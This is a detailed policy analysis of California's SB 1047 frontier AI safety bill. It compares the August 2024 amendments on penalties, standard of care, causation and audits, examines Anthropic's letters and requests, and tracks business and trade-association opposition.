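| Defective protocol, no incident | $20 million; $60 million if a later violation | None | No | Possible, if the court's usual test is met |
| Defect creates an imminent risk to public safety | $20 million; $60 million if a later violation | The same | Yes, if the model poses the risk | Possible, if the court's usual test is met |
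| Defect causes actual harm | $20 million; $60 million if a later violation | The same | Yes, if the model caused the harm | Possible, if the court's usual test is met |

Only the first row shows a change in the maximum penalty. For the last row, however, the final text required the violation itself to cause the harm. If someone misused the model in a way that a proper shutdown plan could not have prevented, the developer would owe no penalty for lacking the plan unless its absence also posed an imminent risk. Under the July 3 text, the state could have sought the penalty in the same case.

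The amended bill still allowed some fines for violations that caused no harm. Employers could face Labor Code penalties for certain violations of the whistleblower rules. Auditors, who faced no fines under the earlier text, could now be fined for breaking the audit rules intentionally or recklessly. Operators of computing clusters could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. This was a large reduction for operators, because the July 3 text had applied the percentage penalties to them too. Under that text, a cloud company that failed to check the identity of the customer in this example could have owed as much as $20 million, even if the customer was legitimate.

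Penalties were always a small part of what a developer would owe after a disaster. The bill's threshold for critical harm from a cyberattack was $500 million of damage, 25 times the maximum first penalty in the example. The August amendments abolished the penalty in cases where there were no damages to pay, which is where it mattered most.

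## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care, and whether the bill was weaker overall

Wiener's August amendments also changed the standard for developers' precautions from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", the ordinary test in negligence law. This somewhat lightened their duty. Other August amendments made the bill stricter, especially on audits, so the three removals alone do not show whether it became weaker overall.

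### The two standards

The July 3 text required a protocol that, if followed, "provides reasonable assurance that the developer will not produce" a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to specify tests and test results that would give the same assurance. The text's only definition of the phrase was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". In financial auditing, reasonable assurance means a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a court might have adopted that meaning.

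The final text referred instead to the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model. The protocol had to describe protections that would fulfill this duty and a testing procedure that evaluated the risk with reasonable care. Calvin explained reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the test from how much confidence a protocol justified to how the developer had acted. For example, a developer might use the best available tests for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, even though experts agree that these tests often miss dangerous abilities. Under the July 3 text, the Attorney General could argue that the protocol gave no reasonable assurance, however hard the developer had tried. Under the final text, the developer could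 answer that no reasonable developer would have done more. It might still lose, because a reasonable developer that couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous might delay training it.

Calvin wrote that the amendments replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care "throughout the bill", but several duties had never depended on the old phrase. The July 3 text already required "reasonable safeguards" before release and "other reasonable measures" against critical harm. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk mentioned neither reasonable assurance nor reasonable care, and it survived with a slight change in wording. The July text banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm, and the final text changed "can" to "will". The July wording might have banned a model that was probably capable of great harm even if no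 one was likely to use it that way. The final wording made the likelihood of harm more important.

The amendments also stopped requiring developers to name specific tests and passing results before training. Developers instead had to record their tests and results before release. Calvin justified the change by saying that developers often revise their tests as they learn more, so they might not be able to specify them in advance. That is sensible, but the old rule made it harder for a company to lower its standard for passing after a disappointing test, because the company had already named a passing result before training.

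### What the bill added to ordinary negligence law

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code already makes people and companies responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the analysis for the April hearing, listed this rule as existing law. Supporters of the amended bill often relied on the rule. Brookings argued that because AI developers already owed reasonable care, the bill "largely clarifies" what such care means for the most advanced models. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the amended text, described the bill as clearer than existing tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful injuries.

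This is a fair description of the standard of care but not of the whole bill. Negligence law does not generally require a company to write a safety plan, publish it, hire an outside auditor or report a near miss to the state. Nor can anyone win a negligence case against a careless developer whose model has not hurt anyone, but under the final text the Attorney General could at least have asked a court to order such a developer to comply with the bill.

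The bill might also have helped victims who sued under existing law, because it preserved their rights and gave them more evidence. They could have compared a company's published protocol with its audit report to see whether it had kept its promises. Under California's Evidence Code, courts also presume negligence in some cases where a person breaks a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability under the bill to its customers, and let courts look past corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid liability.

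### Whether the new standard was lower

Brookings thought the amended bill was probably weaker overall. It judged that reasonable assurance had likely required more care and more confidence in the result than reasonable care, but that reasonable care had hundreds of years of precedent. It expected "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

Calvin presented the change as a clarification. He wrote that models can behave unexpectedly and no one can foresee every harm, so the new wording made it clearer that the bill was about testing and reducing risk. Trade associations complained that even reasonable care was too vague a standard for AI.

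The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Courts often judge care by comparing a company with others in its field, but only a few companies train models this large, and Brookings acknowledged that best practices for discovering what models can do were still developing. A developer can't work out from old cases about surgeons and railroads how many weeks of testing are enough. But vagueness is a weak argument against the amendment, since reasonable assurance had even less precedent behind it. It is also a weak argument against the bill, because even without the bill, a court would have to decide what reasonable care meant if an AI model caused a disaster.

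The text best supports Brookings's view that the duty became narrower, though the difference was probably modest. Both standards were tied to "unreasonable risk", so a court would have had to decide what was reasonable under either. Reasonable care also becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

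For example, suppose a test costs $2 million and would reduce the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point. The test would prevent an expected loss of $5 million, so reasonable care would require it. Courts do not apply the formula mechanically, and no one can estimate the probabilities well for a new kind of model. Still, reasonable care would probably have been a demanding standard for models capable of mass casualties.

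The amendment also answered an objection that rested partly on a mistake. Critics had claimed that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that their models were safe, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible". Brookings pointed out that the bill had expressly ruled out any need for certainty, and thought the misreading had probably helped cause the change. Mowshowitz assured readers that no one would have to "prove" anything under the amended bill, which was also true of the July 3 text. Wiener therefore gave up a somewhat stricter standard partly because critics had greatly overstated how strict it was.

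### How a court would judge care

The final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
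- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm

Most of this was not new. Under the June text, printed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Frontier Model Division was to weigh five similar factors when it drafted model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt or ignore. The August amendments put the factors into the bill, where a court could not ignore them, but left out a question about whether fully following the protocol might have prevented the harm.

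Under these factors, a company could not excuse itself by strictly following a weak protocol, and it would gain little from a strong one that its engineers ignored. Companies might have promised less so that they had fewer promises to break. The comparison with other developers would discourage this if at least one of them set a high standard, but if they all had low standards, each would look normal.

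The factors were not conclusive, so a court could still have found the whole industry careless. American courts have long been able to do this. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most tugs did not carry them. The drawback for developers was that no protocol, however good, would have guaranteed that they had taken reasonable care.

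### Harms that a developer "caused or materially enabled"

The July 3 text covered critical harms that a model "caused or enabled". Almost any contribution might count as enabling, so the August amendments changed the phrase to "caused or materially enabled". They also limited critical harms to those the developer had caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

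Calvin gave the example of a criminal who makes a safe model dangerous but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The original model's developer would not be responsible, because the model made no real difference. Calvin said ordinary tort law would lead to the same result and that the bill had never been meant to override it.

The bill did not define "materially". According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's act, which is known as a "but-for" test. Cases would be harder if the model's help was substantial but not essential. Suppose a model lets a group build a weapon in two months instead of two years. A strict but-for test might clear the developer if the group would have succeeded eventually, even though the authorities lost almost two years in which to stop it. But "materially"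 suggests that substantial help would be enough, and California courts usually ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing harm, so the developer might well have been liable.

The new wording partly restored a limit that the Assembly committee had removed in June. Until then, the bill counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee worried that this would exempt the maker of an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could just as easily have used a knife. The August wording avoided that problem by limiting responsibility only for harms that a model helped people to cause. The word "caused" still covered harms that a model brought about itself.

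### What the August amendments strengthened

| Provision | July 3 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| First mandatory audits | From January 1, 2028 | From January 1, 2026 |
| State rules for auditors | Guidance | Binding regulations |
| Public access to protocols and audit reports | Only the division's summary of developers' certificates | Redacted copies of both |
| Ban on models that pose an unreasonable risk | Release, and commercial or public use | Release, and any use except training, evaluation and legal compliance |
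| Exception for publicly available information | Anything publicly accessible elsewhere | Only what an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |

One of the last two versions of the bill moved the audit date from 2028, as it stood on July 3, to 2026, as it stood on August 22. Calvin's overview of the August 15 amendments describes the binding rules for auditors and the new penalties but does not mention the earlier date. The first audits might not have been very strict, however. According to the bill's official summary, the Government Operations Agency had until January 1, 2027, to issue its regulations. Until then, auditors might have had only the bill's general instruction to follow their profession's best practices.

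The penalties for auditors were poorly drafted. The final text banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report, but the penalty clause cited the neighboring paragraph, which required developers to publish the report. This mistake probably did no harm, because another part of the clause penalized auditors for intentionally breaking the other audit rules, which would cover a knowing misrepresentation. More seriously, the clause set the $50,000 maximum for a first violation "of Section 22604", which applied to computing clusters and not to auditors. A dishonest auditor could have argued that the bill set no clear penalty for a first offense. Even if a court had rejected that argument, $50,000 is small compared with the cost of training a covered model.

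Publishing the protocols was probably a larger gain. Journalists, researchers and competitors could have compared companies' protocols, and a developer that materially changed its protocol would have had 30 days to publish the new version. But developers would have chosen their own redactions, and could have hidden a great deal as trade secrets. Calvin expected audits to discourage this.

The wider ban has received less attention but could have mattered a great deal. The July version covered only release and commercial or public use, so a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research could have argued that the ban did not apply. That argument would have been hard to make under the final text.

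The narrower exception for public information also made the bill stricter. Under the July 3 text, a developer might have escaped responsibility for a model that explained how to make a biological weapon if the information was scattered across published papers. Calvin said the new wording would count a harm that depended on expertly combining obscure virology research, because an ordinary person could not have done that.

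### The losses and the balance

One August concession may have weakened the bill by accident. Under a new $10 million minimum, people who spent less than that fine-tuning a covered model would not become developers with duties of their own. But the final text added the same minimum to the definition of a covered model derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties for derivatives would not have applied to it.

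Such copies could be dangerous. Brookings noted that a determined person could remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The gap was probably a drafting error, and a court might have interpreted the bill in a way that avoided it. The protocol still had to address the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally.

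Supporters disagreed about how much the amendments had weakened the bill. Calvin wrote that limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent risk "still protects public safety". He was a sponsor's counsel and the bill still needed votes, so he had reason to play down the losses. Brookings, which defended the bill against many of its critics, thought the limit on enforcement "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Brookings overstated the limit, but it was right that developers had less to fear from being careless.

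A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a developer faces a maximum first penalty of $20 million and could save $3 million by skipping some of the tests in its protocol. If the state had a 20 percent chance of finding out, the expected penalty under the July 3 text could be as high as $4 million, which is more than the developer would save. If skipping the tests had a 1 percent chance of leading to harm or an imminent danger, the expected penalty under the final text would be at most $200,000, well below the savings.

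The figures are invented, and they leave out damages, which could be far larger than any penalty. But the company would owe damages under either version, and it could not pay more than it owned. Damages are therefore least reliable as a deterrent against the largest disasters, the ones the bill aimed to prevent.

Removing the Frontier Model Division weakened oversight, because without its staff the state would have been less likely to notice a skipped test. The August additions made up for some of this, since auditors would have started two years earlier and outsiders could have read the published documents. But the additions included nothing comparable to the lost fines. A published audit report might have exposed a careless developer to embarrassment, a court order or a later negligence suit, but not to a penalty before something went wrong.

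On balance, the final bill was weaker than the July version, because it made violations easier to discover but carried much lower penalties for them. It was less clearly weaker than the February bill, because it dropped the exemption for models judged safe and required outside audits. Companies that worried mainly about fines for paperwork violations had good reason to prefer the final text, but those that mainly disliked audits and disclosure did not.

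## Anthropic's requests and its response when many were granted

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, would have had to comply with SB 1047. Two letters from the company are the closest thing on record to a bargain over the bill. On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, a list of fifteen changes and the terms on which it would support the bill. The committee approved Wiener's amendments on August 15. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) gave Governor Newsom its view of the amended bill.

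The subject line of Anthropic's first letter was "support if amended". The company wrote that it was "committed to supporting the bill if all of our proposed amendments are made". It "may or may not support the bill" if Wiener accepted only some of them, and it would not support the July version.

These terms gave Wiener little reason to accept most but not all of the changes, since accepting fourteen would have guaranteed him no more than accepting one. Accepting all of them would have included the most important change on the list, a full move away from enforcement before harm. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Wiener was reluctant to go that far, although his team liked the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals.

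### The argument for deterrence

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It expected AI systems to soon be able to help with large cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it doubted that companies had enough incentive to manage such risks without a law. It already had an equivalent of a safety and security protocol, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it wanted every developer of a covered model to publish a protocol. But it opposed letting the state decide what a protocol must contain and sue companies for large penalties if theirs fell short.

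Anthropic's main reason was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting their policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company thought officials who had never built AI models could easily choose the wrong rules and lock the industry into poor practices.

Anthropic proposed that each company write and publish its own safety protocol. The state would mostly check that the protocol existed and that the company was honest about following it. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. This would give companies a reason to use their expertise to prevent disasters, and they could change their methods faster than an agency could change its rules.

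This would have made developers responsible for more than most manufacturers are. Anthropic agreed that courts should not hold a laptop maker responsible when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because the maker cannot realistically prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

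The main objection is that after a catastrophe it may be too late for liability to matter. Damages can't compensate people who have died, and a company can lose only what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected loss to the public is $2 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million. Spending $500 million to remove the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though it would be well worth it for the public.

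Deterrence also works badly on people who do not believe in the danger. A developer that sincerely thought a disaster impossible would spend nothing to avoid liability for one, yet its models might be as dangerous as anyone else's. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk" could choose not to guard against risks they doubted, "at their own peril", but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

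Anthropic's own forecasts implied that dangerous models could arrive before prescriptive rules did. In the August letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that serious misuse might come in as little as one to three years. He thought prescriptive rules might start to make sense in as little as two to three. Amodei could fairly reply that bad rules would not stop dangerous models either. Although that is a good argument against detailed technical standards, it is a poor one against penalizing a company that ignores its own protocol.

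Anthropic's detailed list of requests still allowed enforcement before harm in three situations: when a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, when it made materially false statements about one, and when there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. Its request to focus on "actual catastrophes" made it sound as if it wanted to end all enforcement before harm.

### The fifteen requests and the final text

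Anthropic requested six main changes and nine that it called minor. The table compares them with the bill's final text. "Partly" means that Wiener met one element of a request or made a smaller change than Anthropic asked for.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Granted? |
|---|---|---|
| **Main** | | |
| Limit enforcement before harm to the three situations above | Fines only for harm or imminent risk; injunctions for any violation | Partly |
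| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | First of four listed factors | Yes |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division abolished; agency also issues guidance and binding audit rules | Partly |
| Delete the uniform pricing rule | Deleted | Yes |
| Delete customer checks by operators of computing clusters | Kept | No |
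| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Still covers all the developer's safety duties, and dangerous models even if no one has broken a law | No |
| **Minor** | | |
| Expect less precision and reproducibility in testing | Details due before release, not before training, but outsiders must still be able to repeat the tests | Partly |
| Remove a possible catch-22 that could block outside testing | Duties that apply before use no longer cover use for evaluation | Yes |
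| Remove criminal penalties and terms such as "perjury" | Removed | Yes |
| Exclude authorized military and intelligence operations from critical harm, and delete the catch-all category | Catch-all kept; exception only for conflicts with federal contracts | No |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the division | Publication required; copy kept while the model is available and for five years after | Yes |
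| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors need no reporting process of their own, but may not silence or punish workers | Partly |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly |
| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage as a remedy | Deletion no longer named; secure storage not mentioned | Partly |
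| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | 72 hours | No |

Wiener granted five of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly granted six and refused four. The six main requests split evenly among these groups. If partly granted requests count as half, the total is 8 out of 15, which fits Amodei's description of the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei also named three of the four refusals as problems that Wiener had not addressed. He did not mention the fourth, which concerned the catch-all for other grave harms.

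Several scores are debatable. Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division, so a more generous scorer could count that request as granted. But Anthropic wanted the Government Operations Agency to be able only to raise the computing thresholds, so that the bill would cover fewer models over time. The final text let the agency raise or lower them and gave it other powers.

Wiener narrowed enforcement less than Anthropic wanted in one respect and more in another. The Attorney General could have sought an injunction over any violation, not just in the three situations Anthropic proposed. But a company that never published a protocol, or lied about following one, would have faced none of the bill's large fines unless harm or an imminent risk resulted. Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to act early in those cases, though it did not specify a remedy.

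The exception for federal contracts, which was not in the July 3 text, might have eased some of Anthropic's worry about government work, but it suspended a developer's safety duties only where they strictly conflicted with a contract's terms. The definition of critical harm still did not exclude authorized military operations, and it kept the catch-all, so the request counts as refused.

On fine-tuning, Wiener adopted Anthropic's $10 million figure but not its percentage. For a model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's formula would have set the threshold at $50 million. The request about publishing protocols counts as granted even though developers still had to send the Attorney General annual statements and incident reports.

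The most generous scoring of these cases gives 10 points out of 15 and the strictest gives 7.5, so the result does not depend much on the scorer. The larger weakness is that the count weighs a reporting deadline the same as the whole enforcement system. It also omits changes Anthropic never requested. None of the fifteen requests concerned outside audits, but the stricter audit rules added in August came first among Anthropic's remaining concerns.

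A match between a request and an amendment does not prove that Anthropic caused the change. Many critics had attacked the perjury clause, and Calvin attributed the removal of the uniform pricing requirement to feedback from startups and larger companies. Still, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments in the Appropriations Committee. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that Wiener had said many of the changes addressed concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry.

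### The August letter

Amodei told Newsom that the bill was "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". He thought companies like his could probably manage the bill's burdens, and said the amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's fear that the bill would hinder innovation.

Anthropic saw three main benefits in the bill. First, every developer of a covered model would need a safety protocol and would have to be honest about it. Some companies still had no protocol, and nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its safety tests. Second, linking liability to the quality of a protocol would encourage companies to write effective ones. Third, Amodei hoped the bill would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, and not only in more powerful models.

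Amodei worried that officials might use their rules for auditors to influence the content of developers' protocols, even though the state's guidance on protocols would not be binding. Auditors had to check compliance with the broad duty of reasonable care. His best understanding was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also called injunctions issued before any harm had occurred "a vector for overreach", and repeated Anthropic's objections to the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower provisions. He expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

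Much of the letter was about AI regulation in general. Amodei wanted any law to make safety practices transparent, give companies an incentive to make them effective, and avoid unnecessary burdens. He called a framework that roughly met these requirements "critical" but, as Fortune (2024) noted, did not insist that it be SB 1047.

### Whether it was an endorsement

The August letter was not an endorsement. Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill, and the subject line gave only the bill's number and author, whereas July's had stated a position. When Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, shared the letter online, he wrote that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits", according to McKay, in *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill*. By contrast, the company explicitly endorsed another of Wiener's AI bills a year later, in an announcement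 titled *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*.

But Anthropic went beyond neutrality in the letter by telling the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm. It had moved from refusing to support the bill to cautiously favoring it, and it gave the amendments as its reason. That is good evidence that the concessions changed its position, even though they did not win the formal support it had offered if all its requests were granted.

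Press reports often blurred the difference between a favorable assessment of the bill and formal support. The headline of Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* was accurate, but Cyprus Mail (2024) ran the same report under a headline saying that Anthropic "supports" the bill. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* said the company had "announced its support". McKay's headline also referred to support, though the article quoted Clark's denial. "Cautious support" is a reasonable description in everyday English, but it is misleading in a legislature, where support is a formal position.

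Wiener's office was more careful, although it had the most to gain from claiming Anthropic's support. Its releases on the final votes, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters but did not mention Anthropic.

### The dispute over Anthropic's conduct

Some supporters of the bill thought Anthropic had weakened it and then withheld full support. Their complaint began with the July letter. A researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that colleagues working on safety seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Lovely also cited a Vox report that the letter had disappointed safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome more oversight.

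Lovely also raised Anthropic's business ties. The company had taken $6 billion from Google and Amazon, and it belonged to TechNet, one of the trade associations opposing the bill. Membership alone proves little, because Anthropic's stated position differed from TechNet's. The request to drop customer checks looks more suspicious, since cloud companies such as Amazon and Google would have had to carry them out. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with the safety of developers' models. Its letters are not enough to determine whether its investors' interests also influenced the request.

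The claim that Anthropic weakened the bill is partly right. Mowshowitz thought the compromises in keeping with the July letter had somewhat reduced the bill's protections. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, and the loss of pre-harm fines reduced safety more than any other change in the amendments. But Anthropic had not asked Wiener to remove penalties for companies that ignored their protocols or lied about them, so the amended bill was arguably weaker than Anthropic's proposal in this respect. Granting all of Anthropic's requests would have weakened the bill further in other respects, for example by narrowing whistleblower protection and giving developers 15 days to report an incident.

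Anthropic's best defense is that its August letter made it the bill's most useful ally in the industry. Opponents said the bill would cripple AI development in California. Anthropic, which trained some of the world's most advanced models and would have had to comply, told the governor that the burden was probably feasible. A safety group could not have said this with the same authority. According to Lovely, no major AI company supported the bill before the amendments, and Anthropic's conditional letter was the "nearest thing to industry support".

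Anthropic would have been an even more useful ally if it had asked Newsom to sign. Amodei's letter gave the governor an argument for the bill, but also a list of defects from a company known for its concern about safety. Anthropic had said that it might not support the bill if Wiener accepted only some of its requests, so it did not break a promise. But its caution is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statements that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. The natural conclusion from those statements was that Newsom should sign.

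Whether Wiener made a good trade depends on whether the July version would have passed without the amendments, which the two letters cannot show. If it would have, he gave up important fines for a hedged letter. If the Appropriations Committee would have stopped it, the amendments saved the bill, and Anthropic's list helped him see which changes a regulated company cared about.

### Whether a narrower bill attracted wider support

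In July Anthropic blamed the broad opposition to the bill "in large part" on provisions that were not essential to safety. It hoped that removing them would lead "a wider range of stakeholders" to support the bill. Wiener made only about half the requested changes, so this was never fully tested. But if Anthropic was right, those changes should have won over at least some other critics.

The August version of the bill did not satisfy Dean Ball, a technology policy writer. He had criticized the bill since its introduction, but he found Anthropic's letter sensible and hoped for a workable compromise. In *SB 1047 is Amended*, he wrote that the Frontier Model Division still existed "in all but name" and that state guidance would in practice become binding. He had also understood Anthropic to want liability to depend largely on how a company's protocol compared with those of its competitors, but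 the final text made that comparison only one of several factors.

Some of these complaints support Anthropic's prediction because they concern requests that Wiener met only in part, but others do not. Ball objected to mandatory audits, which Anthropic had not asked Wiener to remove, and to the reasonable care standard, which Anthropic's own list used. Accepting the whole list would probably not have satisfied him. He admitted that he was perhaps reacting to "any compromise" on a bill he had always considered fundamentally flawed.

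The national business lobby also remained opposed. On August 22, the day after Amodei's letter, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) urged the governor to veto the bill if it passed. The Chamber called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. It objected to California acting at all, so removing a state agency and a perjury clause could not resolve its objection.

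Amodei offered a different explanation in August, writing that the bill had attracted so much opposition "in part" because its supporters had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". If so, the same concessions might have won more support in the spring. That is plausible for critics who, like Anthropic, shared the bill's aims and disliked its methods, but much less so for those who opposed any state law on AI safety.

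## Business and trade associations before and after the amendments

Anthropic had predicted that a narrower bill would attract wider support, but the leading trade associations opposed SB 1047 to the end. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of these associations, got several changes it had wanted. It acknowledged two of the changes but still told lawmakers to vote no.

### Registered positions in April and June

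The number of outright opponents more than doubled during the spring, according to the lists that the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published for their hearings.

| Registered position | April 2 | June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 41 | 39 |
| Support if amended | No such heading | 2 |
| Oppose unless amended | No such heading | 2 |
| Oppose | 9 | 19 |

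All nine April opponents were still on the list in June. Of the ten newcomers, only the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were obviously connected to the technology industry. The others included the National Federation of Independent Business, a Los Angeles business federation, a coalition of small and disabled veterans' businesses, and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply traffic barriers. BSA and California Life Sciences, which opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, were not on the April list, so they had not softened an earlier position.

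Small-business groups joined the opposition just after Wiener had limited the bill to models costing more than $100 million to train, far more than almost any small business could afford. The Senate had passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, and groups often don't write letters about a bill until it has passed one chamber, so the timing doesn't show that the concession backfired. Several of the groups may also have simply added their names to the Chamber's coalition letter.

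The June list predates the August amendments, so it cannot show their effect. The associations' own letters are better evidence of that effect than any committee's list, because committee staff carry forward a group's old position until it sends a new one.

### Letters after the August amendments

On August 23, the day after the last amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition sent Assembly members a floor alert, a short letter that tells lawmakers how a group wants them to vote. The *Floor Alert* said the coalition "strongly" opposed the bill and that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had also opposed the bill in April, posted the alert on its website.

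Five days later, before the Assembly had voted, eight organizations asked Governor Newsom for a veto. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) listed them as Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. Six of the eight had not been on the June list, which shows that public opposition was still spreading after Wiener had made his largest concessions. It is not evidence that the amendments created new opponents, because the six may have disliked the bill for months without registering a position.

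Chamber of Progress had changed its argument by August. In the spring it had complained that the bill treated models built on existing ones too leniently, and the June amendments partly met that complaint by making developers responsible for derivatives as well as original models. In the part of the August letter that the group publicized, the signatories instead called the harms the bill addressed "theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". They also complained of compliance costs and uncertainty about which models the bill covered.

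After the Assembly vote, Todd O'Boyle, Chamber of Progress' senior technology policy director, said the Legislature was passing laws based on "science fiction fantasies of what AI could look like" (*CA Legislature Passes AI Bill*, 2024). Wiener could not have met that objection by changing the penalties or the standard of care, because any safeguard against an imaginary danger would be an unnecessary burden.

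### The Chamber coalition's objections

The table lists the coalition's main objections from April to August and compares them with the final text. For April and June it covers only the passages that committee staff quoted, so the coalition may have raised a point in those months even where the table shows a dash.

| Objection | April | June | August 23 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must judge a model's safety before training it | Yes | Yes | Change credited | Met |
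| Developers could face criminal liability | – | Yes | Change credited | Met |
| The bill covers fine-tuning by ordinary customers | Yes | – | – | Met |
| State rules would conflict with federal ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
| Key terms are new or vague | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
| Penalties are too harsh | – | Yes | – | Partly met |
| Developers are liable for other people's misuse | – | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
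| The shutdown requirement is unworkable | – | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
| Startups and researchers would suffer | – | Yes | Yes | Partly met |
| The bill regulates the technology and not its risky uses | – | Yes | Yes | Unmet |
| Cloud companies must check their customers | – | – | Yes | Unmet |
| The definition of critical harm is too broad | – | – | Yes | Unmet |
| The bill uses computing power and cost to identify dangerous models | – | – | Yes | Unmet |

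Wiener fully met three of the 13 objections, partly met six and left four unmet. The coalition adjusted its letters to the amended bill and dropped the three objections he had fully met. It credited him with changes on perjury and "the timing of training". The latter phrase probably refers to the catch-22 objection or to the August change that let developers specify their tests later. The coalition did not mention the abolition of the Frontier Model Division or the new limits on fines, which were among his largest concessions. It said the amendments had left "the vast majority" of its core concerns unanswered.

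One new complaint in the alert was that the bill relied on computing power and cost instead of capability, and would leave cheaper, more efficient models "unchecked". Wiener had made this problem worse in June when, trying to satisfy critics, he deleted a performance test that would have covered such models. The coalition's criticism was reasonable, but restoring the test would have extended the bill to more companies, and it's hard to believe the coalition would have welcomed that.

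The customer checks had been in the bill from the start, so the complaint about them was not a response to any amendment. In its alert, the coalition objected that cloud companies would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". That wording was two months out of date. The Assembly privacy committee had changed "deploy" to "train" in June, and the official summary of the final version in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) also has "train". The change made little difference to cloud companies, which would have had to question their customers either way, but the outdated quotation suggests that the coalition had not rewritten all its arguments for the amended bill.

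Some of the alert's other claims were exaggerated. It compared developers to engine makers who must "guarantee" that nobody will ever misuse an engine and who are "automatically liable" if someone does. The final text required reasonable care, and a developer that took such care would not have been liable under the bill just because a disaster followed. The alert also said that critical harms included automated phishing campaigns, but a campaign would have counted only if it caused mass casualties or damage on the order of $500 million.

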